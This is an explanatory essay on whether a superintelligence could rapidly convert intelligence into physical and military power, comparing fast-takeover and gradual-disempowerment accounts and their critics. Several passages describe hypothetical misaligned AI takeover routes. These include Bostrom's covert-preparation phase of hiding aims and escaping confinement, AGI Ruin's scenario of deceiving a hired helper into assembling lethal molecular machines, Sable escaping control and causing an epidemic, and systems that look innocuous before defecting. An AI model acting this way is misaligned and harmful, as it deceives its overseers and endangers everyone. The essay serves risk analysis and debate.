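# Whether superhuman intelligence converts quickly into physical and military power

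## What does it mean to turn intelligence into power, and why is the speed disputed?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody has built one, but many people who work on AI expect one, and some of them fear that it would be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Whether such a system could overpower humanity depends on more than its intelligence, because plans and designs can exist entirely inside a computer but armies, factories and power stations cannot. Conversion is the process of turning an insight into physical or military power, and people who agree about almost everything else in AI disagree about how long it would take. Some think a superintelligence would need only days or months to acquire weapons that nobody could resist. Others think the need for laboratories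 and factories, and resistance from armed opponents, would hold it back for years.

### Two accounts of losing control

In the fast-takeover account, a misaligned AI seizes control abruptly, before people can respond. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) treats this as the conventional picture and finds it in work by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), Nick Bostrom (2014), Toby Ord (2020) and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), among others. The AI in such scenarios usually needs what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The lead needed depends on the period. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may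 have to be safe from every present and future attack.

In the gradual-failure account, people lose control over years as AI systems accumulate influence inside ordinary institutions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described companies, police forces and legislatures that rely more and more on systems trained to hit measurable targets, such as higher profit or lower reported crime. The measures keep improving while what they once tracked gets worse, and eventually people can no longer steer the result by reasoning. He thought the stock image of a malicious AI catching its creators by surprise was probably wrong.

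Others have since developed the idea further. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones, in which many lesser harms compound until society collapses. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a single leap in AI capability.

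A fast takeover and Christiano's slower account can end in much the same way. In the later part of his story, systems that seek influence make themselves useful and look innocuous for as long as that helps them, then stop cooperating during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. His story differs from a fast takeover in the long period beforehand, when people themselves put the machines in charge of things. A superintelligence could skip that period only if it could build its own sources of power in a few weeks.

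### Five steps from idea to power

Conversion has five steps: design, test, build, deploy and prevail. A new combat aircraft goes through all of them.

Design is mostly thought, so it is where a superintelligence would have its clearest advantage. Engineers choose a shape, an engine, materials and control software, calculate airflow and structural loads, and discard most of their options. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, running at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. At a hundred times human speed, one copy would do a year of a designer's thinking in under four days.

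Engineers have to test an aircraft design physically. They check their airflow calculations in a wind tunnel, bend a sample wing until it breaks, flex another repeatedly to find where cracks start, and have pilots take the prototype a little faster and higher on each flight. Intelligence helps them choose the tests and interpret the results, but the engine still takes as long to run through its test hours. Amodei lists the "speed of the outside world" first among the factors that limit intelligence, followed by missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans and physical law. He also notes that scientific experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. An aircraft that fails a test goes back to design, so the number of rounds matters as much as the length of each one.

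Building things takes machine tools, alloys, electronics, energy and labor. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring very fast industrial growth, but they estimate that new power plants and high-tech factories take around one to three years from order to use, excluding time for permits. Their fastest example, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, took ten months to construct. A clever designer could avoid some of this delay by using parts that existing factories already make.

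A new aircraft has no military effect until the air force has trained pilots and mechanics, stocked spare parts, prepared runways and rewritten its plans. Amodei also uses this example. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. He wants people to ask how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when something else is in short supply, as economists do with labour and capital. Institutions can also be the limiting factor. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), cite air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century although everyone can see the drawbacks.

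Finally, the aircraft has to defeat an opponent that has radar, missiles, its own aircraft and perhaps nuclear weapons, and that studies the new aircraft and adapts. Intelligence helps a great deal with planning and deception, but an excellent plan with a dozen aircraft may still lose to a mediocre one with a thousand.

A hypothetical example shows why critics focus on the later steps. Suppose the aircraft programme takes ten years, four of which are spent only on thinking. A mind that did all that thinking instantly would still need the other six years, and making it smarter would not produce the aircraft any sooner.

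The reply is that a superintelligence could change the human programme or abandon it, rather than just run it faster. It might design an aircraft that needs two rounds of testing where people need ten. It might instead choose a weapon with a shorter chain of steps, and some writers think it could rely entirely on existing technology. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking which materials each route to dominance needs beforehand. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, bioweapons need a laboratory, and cyberweapons need only a computer. The six remaining years in the example apply to only one kind of weapon, so the critics' arithmetic has to be redone for each of the others.

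### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the dispute concerns what happens after design. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, separates two claims that are usually made together. The first is that AI systems will quickly leave human experts far behind once they automate AI research. Epoch's writers find this quite plausible, based on the empirical work they have done and read. The second is that enough such systems could build drastic technologies within a couple of years. Their example is the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process".

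They complain that hardly anyone has done the calculations behind the claim about building. How long a technology takes to develop depends on its difficulty, and a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe. They suggest choosing one technology and defining it concretely, then stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and which machines they control, before estimating the time or resources needed. They consider economic growth rates a poor substitute, because a hundredfold rise in world output would not by itself show whether anyone could build a particular weapon.

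One objection is that nobody can predict what a mind far better than ours would do, so Epoch starts with AIs that are only as good as the top human experts. If one could show that a billion of these would build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could surely do it too. If the expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but both sides would then know which extra ability they are arguing about.

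Epoch's writers also cite rockets as evidence that people can foresee a technology by calculation. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached outer space, that liquid fuels could carry a rocket fast enough for space travel. A correct calculation can therefore come decades before the hardware. But the 41 years don't measure the delay a superintelligence would face, because engineers spent part of that time on further design work that a superintelligence could have done faster.

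A person can accept that superintelligence is possible, and even close, and still expect it to take years to turn into physical and military power. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, and expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse are nearer the fast end of the debate. Even after allowing for experiments and equipment, they think it more likely than not that AI would deliver a century of technological progress in a decade or less, once it matches human researchers. Such progress would be extraordinarily fast, but it would not imply a takeover within weeks. However, their estimate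 is an average over all technology, and a misaligned AI might need only one decisive technology to arrive early.

Some critics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, go further and hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. This is one of their basic premises, but their main argument is about how technology comes to affect society. They describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society: companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. They also say that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

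This applies only in part to a hostile AI. Slow customers and regulators delay a company that wants to sell something, but a system bent on seizing power would not wait for either. Amodei makes a similar reservation about his "constraints from humans," noting that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, but an unaligned one might. A hostile AI would still face delays in making and moving physical things, and people would oppose it if it ignored the law.

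### How far AI has come on each side of the line

By late 2026, AI is much further along in mathematics, code and hacking than in physical work. The five steps help explain why. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof in moments, a failed attempt wastes little, and copying the finished product is nearly free, so testing, building and deploying take almost no time. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted this pattern, with the largest speed-ups in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

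Their snapshot of March 2025 already showed the gap. Only around 200 active users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, still had a higher rating than the best AI, while general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Both comparisons are out of date, since robots were already improving rapidly and software agents have advanced faster than the two writers knew. They cited a doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR, which measures this, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), though some later estimates are nearer four months. In August 2026, Jedlička still counted physical and energy constraints among the limits that will almost certainly apply to future systems.

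### What hangs on the speed

If an AI could turn intelligence into power only slowly, people would have more chances to notice, though they still might not. An AI that needed new factories or repeated trials would have to order materials, hire or deceive workers, and sometimes fail where others could see it. Christiano thinks society may not respond until it has had a clear warning shot. He adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one before a failure they cannot recover from.

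Noticing helps only if there is time to act. For each route to a decisive advantage, Pimpale asks how long an actor would need to control a superintelligence, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee or a few days for a military coup. Much milder accelerations would also strain governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

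The speed of conversion also determines where the danger would be. An AI that could not quickly make its own power would depend on human electricity, chips and labour, perhaps for years, and would have to gain influence by being useful. Christiano says his picture assumes reasonably broad deployment, which becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. People who expect quick conversion therefore have reason to concentrate on what happens before a system leaves the laboratory, while those who expect slow conversion have reason to watch companies, armies and ministries long after it does.

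A long delay would not make people safe, since the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no abrupt seizure of power. But a delay would give people time to resist, which Jedlička thinks the gradual accounts neglect. In his reading, they include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would check them, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation and conflict, which he thinks could begin early because people react to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened.

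## Why do some expect a superintelligence to gain power quickly?

People who expect a fast takeover think a superintelligence would win before any such resistance got going. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued the point in several forms since 2008. Nick Bostrom and others have added to it. Their case rests on four premises:

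1. A superintelligence would think much faster than people do, and could run in many copies.
2. It would also think better, and would have ideas that people would not reach at any speed.
3. The laws of physics allow technology far more powerful than anything we have now.
4. Before it had machines of its own, a superintelligence could get people and companies to do physical work for it.

They conclude that it could obtain decisive weapons before people knew they were in a fight.

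### What each premise claims

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a hypothetical mind that runs ten thousand times as fast as a human brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom notes that the outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. It might therefore prefer to work inside computers, or to act through very small manipulators, because tiny limbs can move faster than large ones. Nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, appears so often in these scenarios partly because it might be the kind of physical work that comes closest to keeping up with such a mind's thinking.

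The argument also needs AI to think better than people, since a fast mind could still have only ordinary ideas. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected them for it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) On this view, human ability is not a natural limit, and an AI that could do science and engineering would soon far surpass people. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

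Narayanan and Kapoor use the same program to make nearly the opposite point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on a loop of practice and improvement, in which a better system could drive in more conditions and so collect better data. This took over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and each round could be only somewhat bigger than the last. Go has exact rules and a lost game does no harm, but most steps between a design and a working weapon are more like driving.

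Few people dispute that physics allows much better technology than ours. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air came out cold, because the design depends on physics they did not know. He applies this mainly to human minds, which we understand badly, and expects a superintelligence to find ways of influencing people that would look like magic even to someone who had seen the plan. The comparison also helps his critics, because even with the design, nobody in the thirteenth century could have made the compressor or supplied the electricity.

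Some expect a superintelligence to gain physical power quickly because it could act through people and suppliers. Firms already make things to order for customers they never meet, and strangers do odd jobs for one another over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system would need only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure.

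Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a superintelligence would probably win eventually. To win within weeks, it would also need designs that work almost immediately, because each failed trial means another order and delivery and gives somebody another chance to notice. *Contra EY*, a critical reply posted about a week after Yudkowsky's list, points out the unstated assumption that the AI can rely on one-shot design, meaning a design that works the first time anyone builds it, with no earlier trials of its kind.

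The critic argued that famously quick projects nearly always depend on slow ones. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but 36 years after the first laboratory synthesis of the kind of molecule it used. The critic used cases like this to estimate that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people. That estimate is weak because the gaps between first discovery and product include long periods when few researchers were working on the problem and nobody would pay for it. The vaccine still shows that a quick success can depend heavily on other people's earlier failures. Yudkowsky would answer that a much better mind needs far less evidence, an idea he dramatised in the story "That Alien Message".

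### From UberTool to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky had his longest argument on the subject in late 2008, with the economist Robin Hanson. Their blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), were mainly about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and stays hidden until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

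Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. It had not become unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

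Yudkowsky replied that what matters most is "recursivity," or how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what it works with. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly quicker, while a better AI design improves the designer itself. He thought recursivity, along with the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson said he was not sure he understood recursivity and could not see why AIs would build up advantages faster than teams of people with tools.

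Recursive self-improvement is a good reason to expect intelligence to rise rapidly, but a weaker reason to expect its rapid conversion into physical and military power, because a smarter designer can't make metal cool faster. Hanson's point about small insights also applies more strongly to physical tools. A million copies of an AI could act as a program's users and find most of its faults overnight, but they couldn't do the same for a new engine until somebody had built some engines.

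Bostrom's book divides a takeover into four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed" AI that can improve itself with their help. In the recursive self-improvement phase, it becomes better at AI research than they are, and its abilities climb steeply. During covert preparation, it makes a plan, hides its aims, escapes from confinement if it has to, and gathers resources. Overt implementation begins when it no longer needs secrecy, perhaps with a strike against people and any machines that could oppose it. Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which lasts minutes to days, refers to the growth of intelligence. Most of the conversion of that intelligence into physical power would happen during covert preparation, which could last as long as the AI kept looking harmless.

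*AGI Ruin* describes the best-known version of that hidden work. The AI gets online, orders biological molecules from commercial suppliers, and pays or persuades somebody to combine them without revealing what they will make. They form a crude molecular machine that builds better ones. These multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes an early version of the scenario that includes a timetable. The AI takes some hours to take over spare computing power and a few more to solve the design problem, and the parcels arrive in two days.

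Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue in chapter 6 that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. *We'd Lose*, the chapter's online companion, lists whether a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop as one of the chapter's questions, which leads them to ask how many experiments a superintelligence would need. Chapters 7 to 9 follow a fictional AI called Sable, which is not yet superintelligent when it escapes its company's control. It gets money, works through people who mostly don't know what they are working for, and causes an epidemic that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI and robots. Sable gains technology far beyond ours only late in the story, so it needs human workers for much longer than the AI in *AGI Ruin* does. The story would still hold if nanotechnology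 turned out to be slow to build.

### What Yudkowsky means by a lower bound

A lower bound is a value that the true answer cannot fall below. Yudkowsky thinks detailed analysis has already established a lower bound on what nanotechnology could do, and that the real limits may be higher. He also calls the whole scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. A superintelligence would choose the best plan it could find, so its plan should be at least as good as any plan a human can think of. If the human's plan would work, people would lose at least that badly.

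Yudkowsky's scenario sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the scenario would work. In chess, if a club player finds a way for the world champion to win a game, the champion will presumably do at least as well, perhaps by a line the club player would never have seen. But if the club player has misread the board, the line is no evidence about the position, and the champion may have another way to win or may be losing. Whether the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario are feasible without long experimentation is one of the most disputed questions in the subject.

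He has some reason to be impatient with objections to individual steps. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold, and he says this objection has become less common since the AI system AlphaFold 2 did it well in 2020. But those critics were wrong about a step that takes place in a computer, and most critics are more concerned about the steps that come afterwards.

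Yudkowsky also says the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, his usual example. *AGI Ruin* mentions other ways for an AI to become unstoppable, such as breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulating people through any two-way communication channel. He thinks an AI could succeed if people are wrong to rule out even one of them.

### The argument without any named technology

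Stories about a superintelligence gaining power quickly involve technologies such as molecular machines, engineered disease and robots. Even without any of these technologies, the more general claim that a mind far better than ours, in contact with the world, would find some way to win still has support. People have repeatedly discovered physical effects that earlier generations could not have guessed at, and they will probably discover more.

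The scenario in *AGI Ruin* was fast because the suppliers already existed, the parcels took days and the machines copied themselves. The general argument leaves out these details. Nobody knows the lead time (the delay between ordering something and having it in use) of a weapon that nobody has described. It could be an afternoon or twenty years. The general argument can therefore support "eventually", but a claim of "within weeks" requires at least one route that somebody has examined step by step. Epoch AI's advice to choose one technology and do the calculation applies here too.

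A defender can reply that the AI needs only one quick route and may have many. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10% chance of turning out to be quick. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is quick is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But they may not be independent, and whether the routes share an assumption matters more than how many there are. If all ten depend on one-shot design, and that turns out to be impossible, they fail together, so the total could be little better than 10%.

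Manipulating people remains a possible fast route to power, because it requires no new machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also warn that experiments on AI persuasion may reveal little about this, because participants often lose almost nothing by giving in. In one study, some tests measured only whether people believed a claim, and others measured whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. However, the prediction may not matter much for this argument, because the person who helps the AI in *AGI Ruin* takes what looks like an ordinary job and never knowingly acts against their own interests.

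### Intelligence is not power

A broader objection is that intelligence, however great, isn't what gives anyone control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor say people should worry instead about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI's capabilities might bring it power, and that power might then lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit. They say people who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can stop a very capable system from becoming powerful, and so focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep capable systems from gaining power, with measures such as audits, monitoring and limiting each system to the access its task requires.

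Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison between AI and an unaided human. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, and they think speed rarely matters outside areas such as chess. Where it does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and keep people in charge of the whole. This reply works only while the AI is on its users' side. If the AI itself wants power, its users may contribute nothing but the permissions they give it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, which is a large omission if their essay is used as an answer to Yudkowsky.

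Kelly accepts that people will probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, but he expects "not much" to happen the next day. He calls the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem "thinkism". Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new without a particle collider, he says, and research on ageing has to wait for slow processes in cells. His later essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) adds that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He overstates the point about the collider, because a better physicist might find something new in existing results. His examples also concern large open questions about nature, such as ageing, which a hostile AI wouldn't need to answer to win a war.

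Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, makes a more political version of the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, and it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition makes it trivially true that a superintelligence would be powerful, so the argument shows nothing. If intelligence instead means something closer to skill with abstract concepts, the most intelligent people plainly do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you.

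Patel does think intelligence matters for groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, without any single AI outwitting the world. This is close to the gradual-failure account. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used the same evidence against him, arguing that thousands of nearly identical copies with a shared goal would resemble a nation more than a lone genius, and could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill.

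Patel and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of power. A president needs millions of people to accept his authority, but the AI in *AGI Ruin* needs a few suppliers, one willing helper and a weapon that works. If an AI could easily get such a weapon, it would hardly need people's trust. Otherwise, it would have to gain power in roughly the way that people do.

### Humans and other animals

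The most common reply to the claim that intelligence is not power is that humans used their intelligence to dominate every other animal. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet, as Bostrom observes, their survival now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do. Humans gained this control without other species granting it. If a difference in intelligence gave us that much control, a greater difference might give a superintelligence the same control over us.

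Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute human power to our knowledge, tools and technology, writing that there are few biological differences between ancestral and modern humans. Yudkowsky's dates can support this view. He describes a human takeoff of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in. People with brains like ours therefore lived by hunting and gathering for four-fifths of that time, and the industrial age takes up only about the last half of one percent. Yudkowsky, however, stresses that the whole takeoff was quick by the standards of natural selection, and that much of the advanced technology came in a burst at the end.

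The two readings are compatible. Gorillas had the same 50,000 years and did not build up anything similar, so brains were necessary. But brains alone were not enough for power on the modern scale, or it would have come much sooner. It is harder to know why the tools took so long. Some of the delay came from small populations, poor communication and the loss of knowledge when people died, and a superintelligence would have none of those problems. Some of it came from having to try things, since a farmer breeding better wheat got one result per harvest, however clever he was. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the delay came from each.

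Unlike early humans, a superintelligence would start with the written record of everything people had learned, and with factories and laboratories already running. But people would own those factories, whereas gorillas never owned early humans' spears. Hanson made a related point in 2008 when he compared the great transitions of the past. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry had much less lopsided outcomes. He attributed this mainly to information leaking from the leaders to everyone else. Gorillas could not copy a spear, but people might copy an AI's inventions or use AIs of their own against it. Yudkowsky expects that to fail because he thinks superintelligences with different goals would make a deal with one another that excluded humanity.

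## How much can be worked out from data that already exist?

A design can only work the first time if the designer already knows enough. If a superintelligence could get that knowledge from existing records, it could skip most of the testing that makes human engineering slow. Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a superintelligence could learn this way, and argued this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008).

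### A picture from another universe

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that works as binary code. After about seven weeks they have sent 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which seem to form a single picture. Scientists have ten years to study it before a second picture arrives. By then two theories remain. One is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is the output of a simple computer program. The second picture shows small movements that fit only the first theory. After the third, the scientists have to make a major revision to the laws of motion, and by the fifth there are hardly any surprises.

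Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from data. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits could at best narrow a million equally likely hypotheses to one. But half a megabyte is four million bits, and the basic laws of physics can be written in very few. He acknowledges that a real picture holds much less information than its size suggests, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to using all of its data.

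Readers of the forum LessWrong tried a small version of the puzzle in 2022. The organiser published a file of numbers that a program had generated from a short mathematical rule, and allowed two weeks to find the rule. According to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, they found it in two days. The organiser counted this as a point for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard number format and contained the program's entire run, whereas scientists usually have a few measurements from a much larger system. The organiser also noted that the output of a cryptographic random-number generator would have been nearly impossible to decode, even though a short program can produce it.

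The end of Yudkowsky's story supports his moral less than the beginning does. The humans get onto the aliens' internet, read a few of their physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. They then solve the alien equivalent of protein folding and trick somebody into mixing the vials that start a takeover. The takeover therefore depends on experiments the aliens had already done. It also takes the humans half a billion years of their own time, which is three days for the aliens.

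### Different laws, same video

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the webcam claim in 2023. titotal conceded that a superintelligence could probably tell from two or three frames that objects exist, that they occupy three-dimensional space and that the apple is speeding up. But the first few frames are unusually informative, and the twenty-first adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

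The larger problem is that many laws would produce the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Even a mind that guessed masses attract each other could not tell from the video whether the force falls with the square of the distance or the cube. A video of two falling apples would not help, because the attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze and would not bring them visibly closer. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

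A small calculation shows why more thought would not settle the matter. Suppose a mind has four hypotheses about falling objects:

| Hypothesis | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Things fall at a steady speed | 50% | 0% |
| The Earth's pull is the same at every height | 25% | 50% |
| The pull falls with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre | 20% | 40% |
| The pull falls with the cube of that distance | 5% | 10% |

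A video of a dropped ball shows it speeding up, which rules out the first hypothesis. That hypothesis held half the probability, so the mind has gained one bit. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each remaining hypothesis by how strongly it predicted the video, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. All three predicted the video equally well, so their proportions stay at 5:4:1. Over a one-metre drop, their predictions differ by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre, so thinking longer about the video would not change these proportions. More videos would not help much, because air resistance disturbs the ball by far more than the difference between the predictions.

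A mind that knew the Moon's orbit could immediately tell whether gravity weakens with the square or the cube of distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a ball near the ground is, so the square law predicts a pull 3,600 times weaker and the cube law a pull 216,000 times weaker. The Moon's orbit fits the square law. This requires no new experiment, since people have watched the Moon for thousands of years, but the mind does need those observations.

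Reasoning can also change the starting probabilities. A mind that had worked through the relevant mathematics might notice that a force spreading out evenly in three dimensions weakens with the square of the distance, and give that law a probability much higher than 20%. Some defenders of Yudkowsky say that general relativity would also look simple to a mind that knew curved geometry well. But the conclusion then depends on a guess about what sort of world the mind is in. titotal illustrates the danger with pictures of an apple and some grass, both made by computer graphics programs that contained no law of gravitation.

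titotal and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", while titotal's reply concerns whether the AI could give it a high probability. Having a theory on a long list is much less useful to an engineer than knowing that it is true. As titotal also says, no real AI would be as cut off as this one. A system that has read a physics textbook already knows the laws that matter for engineering on Earth. What it could lack is knowledge of particular materials, cells, machines and people.

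### What Einstein already had

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They argue that better thinking can replace many experiments, and Einstein is their main example. In 1919 Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson tested general relativity by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait for this test held up no real progress, because the theory was already clearly correct. (They give the wait as eight years, but Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse.)

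Yudkowsky and Soares cite the orbit of Mercury as evidence. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, shifts slightly on each orbit, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of this shift per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity accounts for the whole discrepancy. Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists gave this too little credit because astronomers had found the discrepancy before Einstein had a theory. They are right that the order doesn't matter in itself. A match is weaker evidence when the theorist could adjust the theory until it fitted, but general relativity gave Einstein nothing to adjust.

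Other people had fitted the same 43 arcseconds with wrong theories. Urbain Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. As *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) recounts, the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that gravity would produce the shift if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. Others suggested a ring of dust or asteroids.

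The way these ideas failed gives some support to both sides. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* notes that changing the law of gravity conflicted with accurate observations of the Moon, and that a ring of dust would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus. Careful thought about existing measurements could therefore have ruled out both. Rejecting Vulcan took further observation. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) lists eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 that went partly to search for it. Le Verrier had used much the same reasoning to predict Neptune and Vulcan, and could not have known from that reasoning alone which planet was real.

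Einstein's own earlier theory got Mercury's orbit wrong. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe a 1913 manuscript in which he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein told nobody and kept working on the theory for two more years, though he later listed this result among his reasons for giving it up. Janssen and Renn consider his persistence rational, but point out that it makes the exact match in 1915 seem less important. Einstein had not treated the earlier mismatch as refuting the old theory, so it is hard to say how much the match supported the new one.

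Yudkowsky wrote in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that Einstein had "almost no experimental data to go on" apart from Mercury's orbit, which he used only at the end. Taken literally, this is misleading, because Einstein also knew that Newton's law of gravity was very nearly right across the solar system, that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, and that the speed of light does not depend on the observer's motion. Each of these facts summarises many measurements.

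An earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), fits this history better. He calculates that picking the right answer from 100 million possibilities takes about 27 bits of evidence, and that a 20-bit test would leave about a hundred candidates. He concludes that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence just to think of the right theory. One commenter objected that most theorists are confident but wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that theorists do not produce quintillions of wrong theories for every right one, so luck cannot explain much of their success.

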